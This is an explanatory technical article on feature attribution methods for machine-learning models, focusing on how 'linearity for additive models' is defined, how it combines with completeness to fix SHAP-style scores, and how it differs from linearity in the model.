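# Linearity of feature attribution methods on additive models

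## Attribution methods, additive models and perturbations

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's inputs, or *features*, a score. For example, a bank might use a model that predicts an applicant's risk of default from income, debts and age. The method would score how much each of the three contributed to that applicant's predicted risk. Analysts use such scores to check whether an X-ray classifier depends on a watermark in the image, or to work out what a rejected applicant would have to change.

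There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both put the features in the same order. Nobody knows the right scores for a complicated model, so researchers tend to judge methods by properties they can prove. One of these, linearity, concerns models simple enough for the right answer to look obvious. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature should get the score its own function would get alone.

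Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general definition. A feature attribution method is any function $\Phi$ that takes a model $f$ with $p$ features, a probability distribution $\mu$ over inputs and one particular input $x$, and returns one score per feature. The score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j .$$

A model with several outputs, such as one per class, gets a set of $p$ scores for each output. Since $x$ is one of the arguments, the scores are *local*, meaning that they apply to one prediction, whereas a global importance score describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. Unless further properties are required, even a rule that gives every feature a score of zero for every model counts as an attribution method.

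### Why a method needs something to compare with

$\Phi$ takes the distribution $\mu$ as an argument because the single number $f(x)$ contains no information about how the features produced it. To learn anything about feature $j$, a method has to find out how the model's output changes when feature $j$ changes, and $\mu$ defines which changes to consider.

This decision is easy to miss in a linear model. In $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$, the natural score for feature $j$ is $\beta_j x_j$, the term it adds to the sum. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call this score reasonable but point out that it implicitly compares $x_j$ with zero. In their example, a linear model of height, weight and gender is applied to a man, and the score for his gender depends on how the data code it. The score is 0 if men are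 coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed to keep every prediction the same.

Comparing with the average input fixes this case, because the score then no longer depends on the coding. But the average gender is half male and half female, a value no actual input has, and an average makes even less sense for a feature with several unordered categories. It is therefore common to average over a distribution $\mu$ of reference inputs. A single reference point is the special case in which $\mu$ puts all its probability on one input.

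The choice of $\mu$ depends on the comparison the analyst wants. Often $\mu$ represents a reference population, typically the training data, and is then called the *baseline distribution*. In that case the scores explain how $x$ differs from the reference population, and they depend on the model's behaviour far from $x$. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) regard this dependence as a defect and instead draw replacement values from a Gaussian centred on $x$. Each feature varies independently with variance $\alpha\hat\sigma_j^2$, where $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the feature's variance in the training data and $\alpha$ sets how local the explanation is. *Perturbation distribution* is the general term for the distribution that replacement values come from, and it covers both cases.

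The gradient scores each feature by the slope of $f$ at $x$. This also involves a comparison, with inputs an infinitesimal step away from $x$, even though the scores are the same for every $\mu$.

### Additive models

An additive model has the form

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p),$$

where each *sub-model* $f_j$ is a function of feature $j$ alone. The sub-models can be as curved or jagged as one likes. Linear regression is the case in which they are all straight lines, $f_j(x_j) = \beta_j x_j$, plus a constant that any one of them can absorb. Generalized additive models, a standard tool of statistics since the 1980s, replace the lines with flexible curves that an algorithm fits to data. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, trace these curves from smoothing splines through small decision trees to neural networks. Statisticians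 call them shape functions, and a plot of each one shows the whole model.

Generalized additive models usually add feature contributions on a transformed scale, through a *link function* $g$ with $g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = f(x)$. For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ is typically the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and two features each add 2. The first feature raises the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 38 percentage points, and the second raises it from 0.88 to 0.98, a gain of 10. Only the log-odds are additive in the features, so whether a result about additive models applies depends on whether the analyst is explaining the log-odds or the probability.

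Additive models exclude interactions between features. The simplest model with an interaction is the product $f(x) = x_1 x_2$. In an additive model of two features, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $f_1(1) - f_1(0)$, whatever the value of $x_2$, because $f_2(x_2)$ cancels. In the product, the same step changes the output by $x_2$, which can be 0 or 1, for example, so no sum $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ can reproduce it. Modellers who need interactions can add functions of two features, but they must choose from $p(p-1)/2$ possible pairs, or 190 for twenty features. A model with such terms is in general no longer additive in the sense used here.

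It is tempting to conclude that additive models need no attribution method at all. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) states the common view that the value $f_j(x_j)$ can count as the feature's contribution to the output. This is nearly right, but the value is not unique. As Zhang and colleagues note, one can add any constant $\Delta$ to $f_1$ and subtract it from $f_2$:

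$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \big(f_1(x_1) + \Delta\big) + \big(f_2(x_2) - \Delta\big).$$

The model is still the same function, but the supposed contributions have moved by $\Delta$ in opposite directions. One remedy is to require each sub-model to average zero over the input distribution, which reintroduces a reference distribution. Differences such as $f_1(1) - f_1(0)$ do not have this ambiguity because the constant cancels.

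### Marginal and conditional replacement

Most of the relevant methods keep some features at their actual values and replace the others with random draws. If $S$ is the set of features kept, $x_S$ denotes their actual values and $X_{-S}$ denotes the random values of the other features, which are called *absent*. There are two main ways to make the draws.

*Marginal replacement* draws the absent features without regard to the values of the fixed features, while *conditional replacement* draws them from their distribution given those values. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* considers a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. If height is fixed at 2 metres and weight is drawn from the whole population, some draws will fall below 50 kg, which is unrealistic for a person of that height. Conditional replacement would draw only from the weights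 of people who are 2 metres tall.

For example, suppose that half of a population is 1.60 m tall and weighs 55 kg, and the other half is 1.90 m tall and weighs 85 kg. The input is one of the tall people, and the method keeps height and replaces weight. Under marginal replacement, the new weight is 55 kg or 85 kg with equal probability, which averages 70 kg, whereas under conditional replacement it is always 85 kg.

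With three or more features, marginal replacement removes the dependence between the absent features and the fixed ones, but it can leave the absent features dependent on one another. This happens, for example, when all of them are copied from the same randomly chosen person. A stricter scheme, which Chen and colleagues list separately as the product of marginals, draws each absent feature separately. When all features are independent, these schemes coincide.

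Conditional and marginal replacement are both in use, sometimes under the same name. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method of this family, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined it with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to estimate, they suggested assuming that features are independent, which amounts to marginal replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the most common implementation of SHAP uses the marginal version. Researchers still disagree about which version is better when features are correlated.

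### Value functions and the Shapley formula

Once a method can keep some features and replace the rest, it can assign a number to every set $S$ of kept features. The rule that does so is the *value function* $v(S)$. For SHAP it is the model's average output while the features in $S$ stay at their actual values. With marginal replacement this reads

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big],$$

and with conditional replacement $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Take body-mass index, weight divided by height squared, as the model for the tall person above. With height as the only kept feature, $v(S)$ is 19.4 under marginal replacement and 23.5 under conditional replacement. The value function need not be an average. In VARSHAP, Gajewski and colleagues let $v(S)$ be the variance of the output while the features outside $S$ vary, so that a feature matters to the extent that fixing it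 makes the output less uncertain.

It remains to turn the $2^p$ values of $v$ into $p$ scores. The usual tool comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is the profit she adds by turning up, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there. With features in place of employees, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

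$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in value when feature $j$ joins the features in $S$. The weight in front has a simple meaning: if the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$. The weights for a given $j$ add up to 1, so $\phi_j$ is a weighted average of these changes.

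For two features the sum has two terms. Feature 1 joins either the empty set, with weight $0!\,1!/2! = 1/2$, or the set $\{2\}$, with weight $1!\,0!/2! = 1/2$:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

We can apply this to the product $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at $x = (1, 1)$, with the single reference point $(0, 0)$. Keeping no feature gives $v(\varnothing) = 0 \cdot 0 = 0$. Keeping one gives $v(\{1\}) = 1 \cdot 0 = 0$ and $v(\{2\}) = 0 \cdot 1 = 0$. Keeping both gives $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$, and by symmetry $\phi_2 = \tfrac12$. With the reference point at $(1, 0)$, the same steps give $\phi_1 = 0$ and $\phi_2 = 1$, since the first feature now has the same value in the input and the reference. Sarpong and Commey use this model to argue that two attributions can differ without either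 being wrong, because they are based on different comparisons.

### Completeness, the dummy property and a running example

In the first of these calculations the two scores add up to 1, which is also the difference between the output at $(1,1)$ and the output at $(0,0)$. A method is *complete* if this holds in general, for every model, distribution and input:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f(X)\big].$$

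The gradient is not complete. For the product at $(1, 1)$, it gives each feature a score of 1, and the total of 2 does not equal the difference in output between the input and the reference. Shapley values always add up to $v$ of all features minus $v$ of none, so they are complete whenever $v$ is an average output. VARSHAP's scores add up to the negative of the output's variance when every feature varies, so the method is not complete in the sense of the formula.

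The *dummy property* says that a feature the model does not use gets nothing:

$$f \text{ does not depend on } x_j \;\Longrightarrow\; \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = 0 .$$

In the game-theoretic version, $\phi_j = 0$ if adding $j$ to any set leaves the value $v$ unchanged. Under marginal replacement, this implies that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero attribution, because changing that feature's value doesn't change any output. Under conditional replacement, the implication can fail, because fixing an unused feature may change how the method samples the features correlated with it.

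A small additive model serves as the running example for all of these notions:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2, \qquad x = (1, 0),$$

with reference features $X_1$ and $X_2$ that are independent and standard normal, that is, with mean 0 and variance 1. The sub-models are the straight line $f_1(x_1) = 2x_1$ and the parabola $f_2(x_2) = x_2^2$, and the input sits at the parabola's lowest point. Because the reference features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement produce the same draws. The output at $x$ is 2. The average output over the reference distribution is 1, as $2X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2^2$ averages 1, so the two scores of any complete method must add up to 1.

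## The definition through single-feature sub-models

In the running example, completeness requires the two scores to sum to 1, but many pairs of scores do, such as 1 and 0 or 50 and −49. Linearity for additive models also requires each feature to get the score that the method would give it if its sub-model were the whole model.

### Two published versions

Bilodeau and colleagues call a method $\Phi$ linear if the following holds for every collection of one-variable functions $f_1, \dots, f_p$ whose sum $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$ belongs to the class of models under study. For every distribution $\mu$, every input $x$ and every feature $j$,

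$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the marginal distribution of feature $j$, that is, its distribution when we ignore all other features. In the earlier population of short and tall people, the marginal distribution of height puts probability one half on each of 1.60 m and 1.90 m.

Gajewski and colleagues use the same word for a slightly different property. Their equation is

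$$\Phi(f, \Pi, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \Pi, x_j),$$

and it has to hold for every additive model, but only for perturbation functions $\Pi$ that draw the absent features independently of one another. A perturbation function assigns to each input $x$ a distribution centred on $x$. Once $x$ is given, $\Pi(x)$ is therefore just one particular $\mu$, and the $\Pi$ on the right can only mean the part that concerns feature $j$, because $f_j$ has no other input.

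Apart from notation, the two versions differ in the independence clause. Bilodeau and colleagues state that they assume no independence under $\mu$, so their equation must also hold when features are dependent, such as when income and debts rise together. A method that is linear in their sense is also linear in the sense of Gajewski and colleagues. The converse is false, and VARSHAP itself is a counterexample, because the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only when the terms are uncorrelated. VARSHAP does satisfy the equation with its default Gaussian perturbations, which are independent.

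### What the equation requires

The left side of the equation contains the whole model, the joint distribution and all of $x$, while the right side contains only $f_j$, $\mu_j$ and $x_j$. If the two sides are equal for every choice of arguments, the score of feature $j$ can depend only on these three.

In an additive model, a feature's score must not depend on the values of the other features. If a bank's model of default risk is additive, for example, two applicants with the same income must get the same score for income, however different their debts. This excludes the common practice of rescaling scores so that their absolute values add up to 100%. With rescaling, larger debts would shrink the percentage for income, whereas in a model of income alone, income would always get 100%.

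The quantifier over $\mu$ has a similar effect. If an analyst swaps the reference population for one with the same incomes and the same debts, but paired differently so that high earners now have low debts, the marginals stay the same, so the scores must too. The narrower version does not imply this, because the marginals of independent features already determine their joint distribution.

The equation applies only if the whole model is additive. The model $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + x_2 x_3$ is not additive, because features 2 and 3 interact. Linearity therefore doesn't imply anything about the score of any feature in this model, not even that feature 1, which interacts with no other feature, gets the score of $f_1$.

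This gap matters for software that estimates Shapley values from samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares two estimators on value functions that split into two parts with no shared features. One part is bilinear, which allows interactions only between pairs of features, and the other is arbitrary. PermutationSHAP averages over random orders of arrival, each paired with its reverse. It returns exact Shapley values for the features in the bilinear part after a single pair of orders. KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to sampled sets of features, lacks this property, even if the features in the bilinear part do not interact at all. The paper relates the property to what Apley and Zhu called *additive recovery*. Both estimators are exact when the whole value function is bilinear, which includes every additive model under marginal replacement, so a test on additive models alone would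 not reveal the difference.

### Scores for one-feature models

The right side of the equation has a small formal problem. By definition, $\Phi$ takes a model with $p$ features, but the sub-model $f_j$ has only one, so $\Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j)$ is, strictly speaking, undefined whenever $p$ is larger than 1.

The obvious repair is to regard $\Phi$ as a family of rules, one for each number of features. This seems to be what Bilodeau and colleagues intend, since they also compute scores for one-feature polynomials such as $ax^n - x$. Most methods come with a formula that works for any $p$. For SHAP with $p = 1$, the only set that feature 1 can join is the empty one, with weight $0!\,0!/1! = 1$, and the score is

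$$v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

For VARSHAP the same formula gives $0 - \mathrm{Var}(f(X))$. (In their appendix, Gajewski and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and get the variance with a plus sign.)

One could instead keep all $p$ features and treat $f_j$ as a model that ignores the others. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) do this in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* by writing the model as $f_j \circ \pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ picks out coordinate $j$ of the input. The resulting condition would be weaker. For example, a rule that multiplies every SHAP score by the number of features is not linear in the one-feature reading, because the left side of the equation has a factor of $p$ and the right side a factor of 1. If $f_j$ keeps its $p - 1$ unused inputs, both sides have the factor $p$ and the rule is linear.

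Even the stricter reading only relates the scores of a large model to the scores of small ones, without determining the small models' scores. A rule that gives every feature of every model the same score, such as 7 or 0, is linear because both sides of the equation are always equal.

### How far the sub-models are unique

The definition refers to *the* score of $f_j$, but a model can be written as a sum in more than one way, as the constant $\Delta$ in the previous section showed. If the model has a *product domain*, the $f_j$ in any two such sums differ only by constants. In a product domain, every combination $(x_1, \dots, x_p)$ of possible feature values is a possible input.

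Suppose that $f_1 + \dots + f_p$ and $g_1 + \dots + g_p$ are the same function, and let $h_j = f_j - g_j$. Then

$$h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x .$$

Pick any input $a$ and vary only its coordinate $j$. On a product domain all the points we reach in this way are possible inputs, so

$$h_j(x_j) = -\sum_{\ell \neq j} h_\ell(a_\ell) .$$

The right side does not contain $x_j$, so $h_j$ is a constant $c_j$. Inserting these constants into the first equation gives $c_1 + \dots + c_p = 0$. Conversely, adding constants that sum to zero does not change the model. An analyst can choose $p - 1$ of the constants freely, which determines the last one.

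Whether a given function is additive at all also depends on the domain. Kłopotowski, Nadkarni and Bhaskara Rao ask when a function of several variables can be split into one-variable functions. They allow arbitrary subsets of a product as domains and give a test based on what they call loops. With two features, the simplest loop consists of the four corners of a rectangle. If $f$ is additive, then

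$$f(a, c) - f(b, c) - f(a, d) + f(b, d) = 0,$$

because each of the values $f_1(a)$, $f_1(b)$, $f_2(c)$ and $f_2(d)$ occurs once with a plus and once with a minus. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the earlier example of an interaction, the left side is $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$ on the corners of the unit square. A function is a sum of single-feature functions exactly when all such alternating sums vanish, and if the domain contains no loops, every function on it is additive. Without the corner $(1, 1)$, for example, the unit square's corners contain no loop. On the three that remain, $x_1 x_2$ is always 0, which is certainly a sum of single-feature functions.

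### Constants cannot change the scores

Bilodeau and colleagues quantify over all collections of functions that add up to $f$, so the equation must hold for every decomposition of the same model. With two features, for example, we can again move a constant $c$ from $f_2$ to $f_1$. If we apply the definition to feature 1 before and after the move, we get

$$\Phi(f_1, \mu_1, x_1) = \Phi(f, \mu, x)_1 = \Phi(f_1 + c, \mu_1, x_1).$$

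A linear method must therefore give a one-feature model the same score after a constant is added to it. The same is true of additive models with more features. If a bank raises every applicant's predicted risk by two points, the two points can be included in $f_1$ without changing the score. The argument considers one $\mu$ at a time and does not require dependence between features, so it holds for both published versions.

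This rules out some natural ideas. Scoring a one-feature model by its output $f(x)$ is one of them, since the output moves with the constant. Taimeskhanov and Garreau construct another example for models on the unit square, where feature 1 gets the average output with its value held fixed:

$$\Phi(f, x)_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy .$$

This is the partial dependence of the output on feature 1, with the other feature drawn uniformly. For an additive model it equals $f_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 f_2(y)\,dy$. Adding 5 to the model adds 5 to both scores, so the method is not linear in the sense used here. Subtracting the model's average output from each score would make it linear. The score for feature 1 would then be $f_1(x_1) - \int_0^1 f_1(t)\,dt$, which contains neither the added constant nor any contribution from $f_2$.

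Gajewski and colleagues treat insensitivity to constants, or *shift invariance*, as a separate requirement. They argue that the absolute level of a model's output often means less than the relative contributions of the features. They conclude that a measure of how much the output varies can depend only on deviations from the average, and with a few further requirements they arrive at the variance. Shift invariance is redundant for additive models, since linearity already implies it, but it adds a constraint for models with interactions, where linearity does not apply.

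### The value that completeness adds

Only the scores of one-feature models are still undetermined, and completeness settles them. A one-feature model has a single score, so the sum in the definition of completeness has a single term. Combined with linearity, this gives

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

for every additive model. The first equality is linearity and the second is completeness, applied to $f_j$ on its own. Each feature gets the amount by which its sub-model's output at $x$ exceeds that sub-model's average output over the reference population.

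The result does not depend on the decomposition, because a constant added to $f_j$ appears in both terms and cancels. The two properties are also compatible when features are correlated. Summing over $j$ gives $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, as completeness requires, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent.

In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ at $x = (1, 0)$ with independent standard normal reference features, the scores are

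$$2 \cdot 1 - \mathbb{E}[2X_1] = 2 - 0 = 2, \qquad 0^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_2^2] = 0 - 1 = -1 .$$

They add up to 1, as they should. Feature 2 gets a negative score although its term in the model is zero at this input, because for a typical member of the reference population that term is positive. Moving 5 from one sub-model to the other changes nothing: $(2 + 5) - 5 = 2$ and $(0 - 5) - (1 - 5) = -1$. The Shapley formula leads to the same place. With marginal replacement, $v(\varnothing) = 1$, $v(\{1\}) = 3$, $v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 2$, so

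$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(3 - 1) + (2 - 0)\big] = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 1) + (2 - 3)\big] = -1 .$$

All methods with both properties must agree on additive models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this includes marginal SHAP and, for sufficiently smooth models, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the model along a straight line from a reference point to the input. The agreement ends where interactions begin. For $f(x) = x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with reference point $(0, 0)$, SHAP gives each feature $\tfrac12$, while Integrated Gradients gives

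$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13 \quad \text{and} \quad \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac23 .$$

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that the Shapley values of a model are linear combinations of the components in a decomposition of that model. Some components may involve several features, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing each of these among its features. In an additive model, every component except the constant involves only one feature, so no division is needed.

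Without completeness, the scores can be quite different. With the same reference features, VARSHAP gives −4 and −2 in the running example, since $\mathrm{Var}(2X_1) = 4$ and $\mathrm{Var}(X_2^2) = 2$. Both scores are negative, but this does not mean that either feature lowers the output.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive a similar value in another way. They compare $x$ with a single reference point $x'$ and consider a model $f_j \circ \pi_j$ that has $p$ features but uses only feature $j$. The other features get zero by the dummy property, so feature $j$ gets the entire difference $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$ by completeness. This argument doesn't require linearity. They take the result as a sign that completeness and the dummy property are too restrictive, and they build a framework without them.

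Their complaint has some force, because the score of a sub-model depends only on its output at $x_j$ and its average output, and a steep curve and a flat one can share both. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to prove their impossibility theorem. They change a sub-model far from $x$ until its average produces whatever score they like, while keeping its behaviour near $x$ the same. But on an additive model, $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$ has no obvious competitor as a measure of how much a feature's value moves the prediction away from the average.

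### Hard cases

A constant model $f(x) = c$ is additive, and its sub-models can be any constants that add up to $c$. Linearity then requires each feature to get the score of the zero function, but linearity alone doesn't force that score to be zero. Completeness does, because it sets the score to $c - c = 0$. Hence no feature gets credit for the intercept of a linear regression, or for the average default rate in a credit model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that a contradiction arises if the scores must instead add up to $f(x)$, with no reference value subtracted. The dummy property gives every feature of a constant model a score of zero, so the scores can't add up to $c$ unless $c = 0$.

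An additive model can have several summands that depend on the same feature. For example, $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_1^2 + x_2$ has three summands and two features. The definition assigns one function to each feature, so both terms in $x_1$ belong to $f_1(x_1) = x_1 + 3x_1^2$, and the model is additive. In $x_1 + x_1 x_2$, feature 1 also occurs in two summands, but the model is not additive because no grouping removes the interaction. The rectangle test on the corners of the unit square gives $0 - 1 - 0 + 2 = 1$, whereas an additive model would give 0.

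A model can also be additive when its formula appears to contain interactions. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^2 - 2x_1 x_2$ simplifies to $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and $\log(x_1 x_2)$ equals $\log x_1 + \log x_2$ for positive inputs. Whether a model is additive depends on its outputs, so two programs that compute the same function by different formulas count as the same model.

**Two features that are always equal.** Suppose two thermometers in a cold store have shown the same temperature in every record, and a model computes $f(x) = 5x_1 - 5x_2$. Its output on every record is 0. If the average temperature is −20 °C and today's is −18 °C, a complete and linear method gives the first thermometer $5 \cdot 2 = 10$ and the second −10. These scores describe the model correctly even though today's output is the same as the average output, because if one thermometer fails and drifts by a degree, the output changes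 by 5.

We cannot tell from the data whether such a model is good. On the existing records, $5x_1 - 5x_2$ makes the same predictions as a model that always returns 0, and chance may determine which one training produces. Their scores still differ, because linearity concerns the model's outputs on all possible inputs, including those where the two thermometers disagree.

The definition breaks down if we try to avoid this by admitting only inputs with $x_1 = x_2$. *Geometry of good sets in n-fold Cartesian product* notes that every function on a set in which no two points share a coordinate is a sum of single-feature functions, and the line $x_1 = x_2$ is such a set. Even the product $x_1 x_2$ becomes additive, since it equals $x_1^2$ there. The uniqueness proof also fails, because we can no longer vary one coordinate while holding the other fixed. For any function $h$, $f_1 + f_2$ now equals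 $(f_1 + h) + (f_2 - h)$.

By the argument used for constants, a linear method would have to give $f_1$ and $f_1 + h$ the same score, and so give every one-feature function the same score. This contradicts completeness, under which the zero function gets 0 at today's temperature and the function $h(x_1) = x_1$ gets $-18 - (-20) = 2$. No method is therefore both linear and complete on this restricted domain. Marginal SHAP could not be computed there, because replacing the second reading with one from a day at −22 °C requires evaluating the model at $(-18, -22)$, an input that no record contains.

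## How it differs from linearity in the model

In most papers on feature attribution, *linearity* means something else: when two models are combined, their scores combine in the same way. For all models $f$ and $g$ with the same features, all numbers $a$ and $b$, every distribution $\mu$ and every input $x$,

$$\Phi(af + bg, \mu, x)_j = a\,\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j + b\,\Phi(g, \mu, x)_j .$$

Linearity in the model means that if a neural network is a weighted sum of two others, with weights $a$ and $b$, its attribution scores are the sum of their scores with the same weights. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, describes this as a desirable property.

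The usual motivation for linearity in the model is an ensemble, a group of models combined by averaging or voting. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) mentions this case. If a bank averages two models of default risk, and an applicant's income has an attribution of −4 in one and −2 in the other, its attribution in the averaged model should be −3.

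In linearity in the model, $f$ and $g$ can contain any interactions, so the equation constrains the scores of every model. Linearity for additive models applies only to sums of single-feature functions, but it relates a model of $p$ features to models of one feature, which linearity in the model never does.

### Other uses of "linear" and "additive"

The catalogue of axioms by Sarpong and Commey contains linearity twice. Among the axioms for path methods it means that the scores are linear in $f$. Among Shapley's axioms, where it also goes by the name of additivity, it concerns value functions:

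$$\phi_j(\alpha v_1 + \beta v_2) = \alpha\,\phi_j(v_1) + \beta\,\phi_j(v_2) .$$

The Shapley formula satisfies this equation because it is a weighted sum of the values $v(S)$. Whether the scores are also linear in the model depends on how one computes $v$ from $f$. If $v(S)$ is an average output, combining two models combines their value functions with the same weights, so the scores are linear in the model. If $v(S)$ is a variance, as in VARSHAP, doubling the model's output quadruples $v(S)$, so the scores are not linear in the model.

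Other recent papers also use "linearity" to mean linearity in the model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains the axiom with a weighted average of model outputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take their definition of an attribution method from Bilodeau and colleagues but their definition of linearity from Sundararajan and colleagues. A reader used to this literature could easily have the wrong property in mind when reading "complete and linear" in the impossibility theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues also call the dummy property "Sensitivity(b)", while Taimeskhanov and Garreau call it "Sensitivity".

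The word "additive" causes similar trouble. Lundberg and Lee define *additive feature attribution methods* as those whose explanation has the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_p z_p ,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Here the explanation $g$ is a sum, while the model $f$ can be anything. Take the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with reference point $(0, 0)$, where each feature has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$. The explanation is $g(z) = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2$. With only feature 1 present, it gives $\tfrac12$, but the model's output is $1 \cdot 0 = 0$.

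Having this form implies little about how a method treats additive models. Even a rule that gives every feature a score of 7 has it, and setting $\phi_0 = f(x) - 7p$ makes the explanation match the model's output at $x$ exactly. Sarpong and Commey use "additive" for methods that aim at completeness, which is yet another requirement.

### From linearity in the model to linearity for additive models

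Linearity in the model implies linearity for additive models if two more conditions hold. One is the dummy property. The other has no standard name and says that dropping features the model ignores doesn't change the score of the feature it uses:

$$\Phi(f_j \circ \pi_j, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j) .$$

As before, the model $f_j \circ \pi_j$ takes all $p$ features as input but uses only feature $j$, whereas $f_j$ on the right takes only feature $j$ as input.

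For the proof, write the additive model as $f = f_1 \circ \pi_1 + \dots + f_p \circ \pi_p$. Then

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \Phi(f_k \circ \pi_k, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j \circ \pi_j, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j) .$$

The first equality follows from linearity in the model with all weights equal to 1. The second follows from the dummy property, which removes every term except $k = j$ because the model $f_k \circ \pi_k$ ignores feature $j$ whenever $k \neq j$. The last equality is the condition on dropping features.

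In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(1, 0)$, we can treat each term as a separate model of both features. Marginal SHAP gives the scores $(2, 0)$ for $2x_1$, which doesn't use the second feature, and $(0, -1)$ for $x_2^2$, which doesn't use the first. These add up to $(2, -1)$, the scores calculated earlier for $f$.

The proof requires the class of models to contain each $f_k \circ \pi_k$ and their partial sums, since otherwise the method has no scores to add. Taimeskhanov and Garreau avoid this problem by assuming the models form a vector space. The proof does not assume that the features are independent, but when they are correlated, a method may lack the dummy property, as can happen with conditional replacement.

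For complete methods with the dummy property, the condition on dropping features holds automatically, because both sides then equal $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$.

### Why linearity in the model is not enough

Consider the method that gives every feature the model's output as its score:

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) .$$

A method that gives every feature the model's output as its score is linear in the model, because the output of $af + bg$ at $x$ is $af(x) + bg(x)$. It also satisfies the condition on dropping features, since unused inputs don't affect the output. But it lacks the dummy property, because feature 2 scores $x_1$ in the model $f(x) = x_1$. In the running example both features score 2, although the sub-model $x_2^2$ would give feature 2 a score of 0 on its own, so the method is not linear for additive models.

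Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the Riesz–Markov representation theorem to show what linearity in the model implies by itself. They consider continuous models on the unit cube and methods whose scores change only slightly when the model changes slightly. If such a method is linear in the model, the score of feature $j$ is a weighted integral of the model's outputs, with weights that can be positive or negative. The weights may depend on $x$ and $j$, but not on $f$.

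The method $\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x)$ puts a weight of 1 on the input $x$ and no weight anywhere else. Suppose we also put a weight of −1 on the point that matches $x$ except that feature $j$ has a reference value $x'_j$. Any function that ignores feature $j$ has the same value at both points, so its two weighted values cancel. The score for an additive model becomes $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$, and the method is now linear for additive models. In general, this linearity requires the weights for feature $j$ to cancel for every function of a single other feature.

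A method can also violate the dummy property on purpose. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes Integrated Gradients so that a feature gets credit for its effects on other features. One application is to transcription factors, proteins that regulate how active a gene is. If a model uses only the regulated gene's activity, Integrated Gradients gives the transcription factor no credit, while the causal method gives it part of the gene's credit. The causal method needs a causal graph, which records which features influence which, and a *surrogate*, a model that predicts each feature from its causes.

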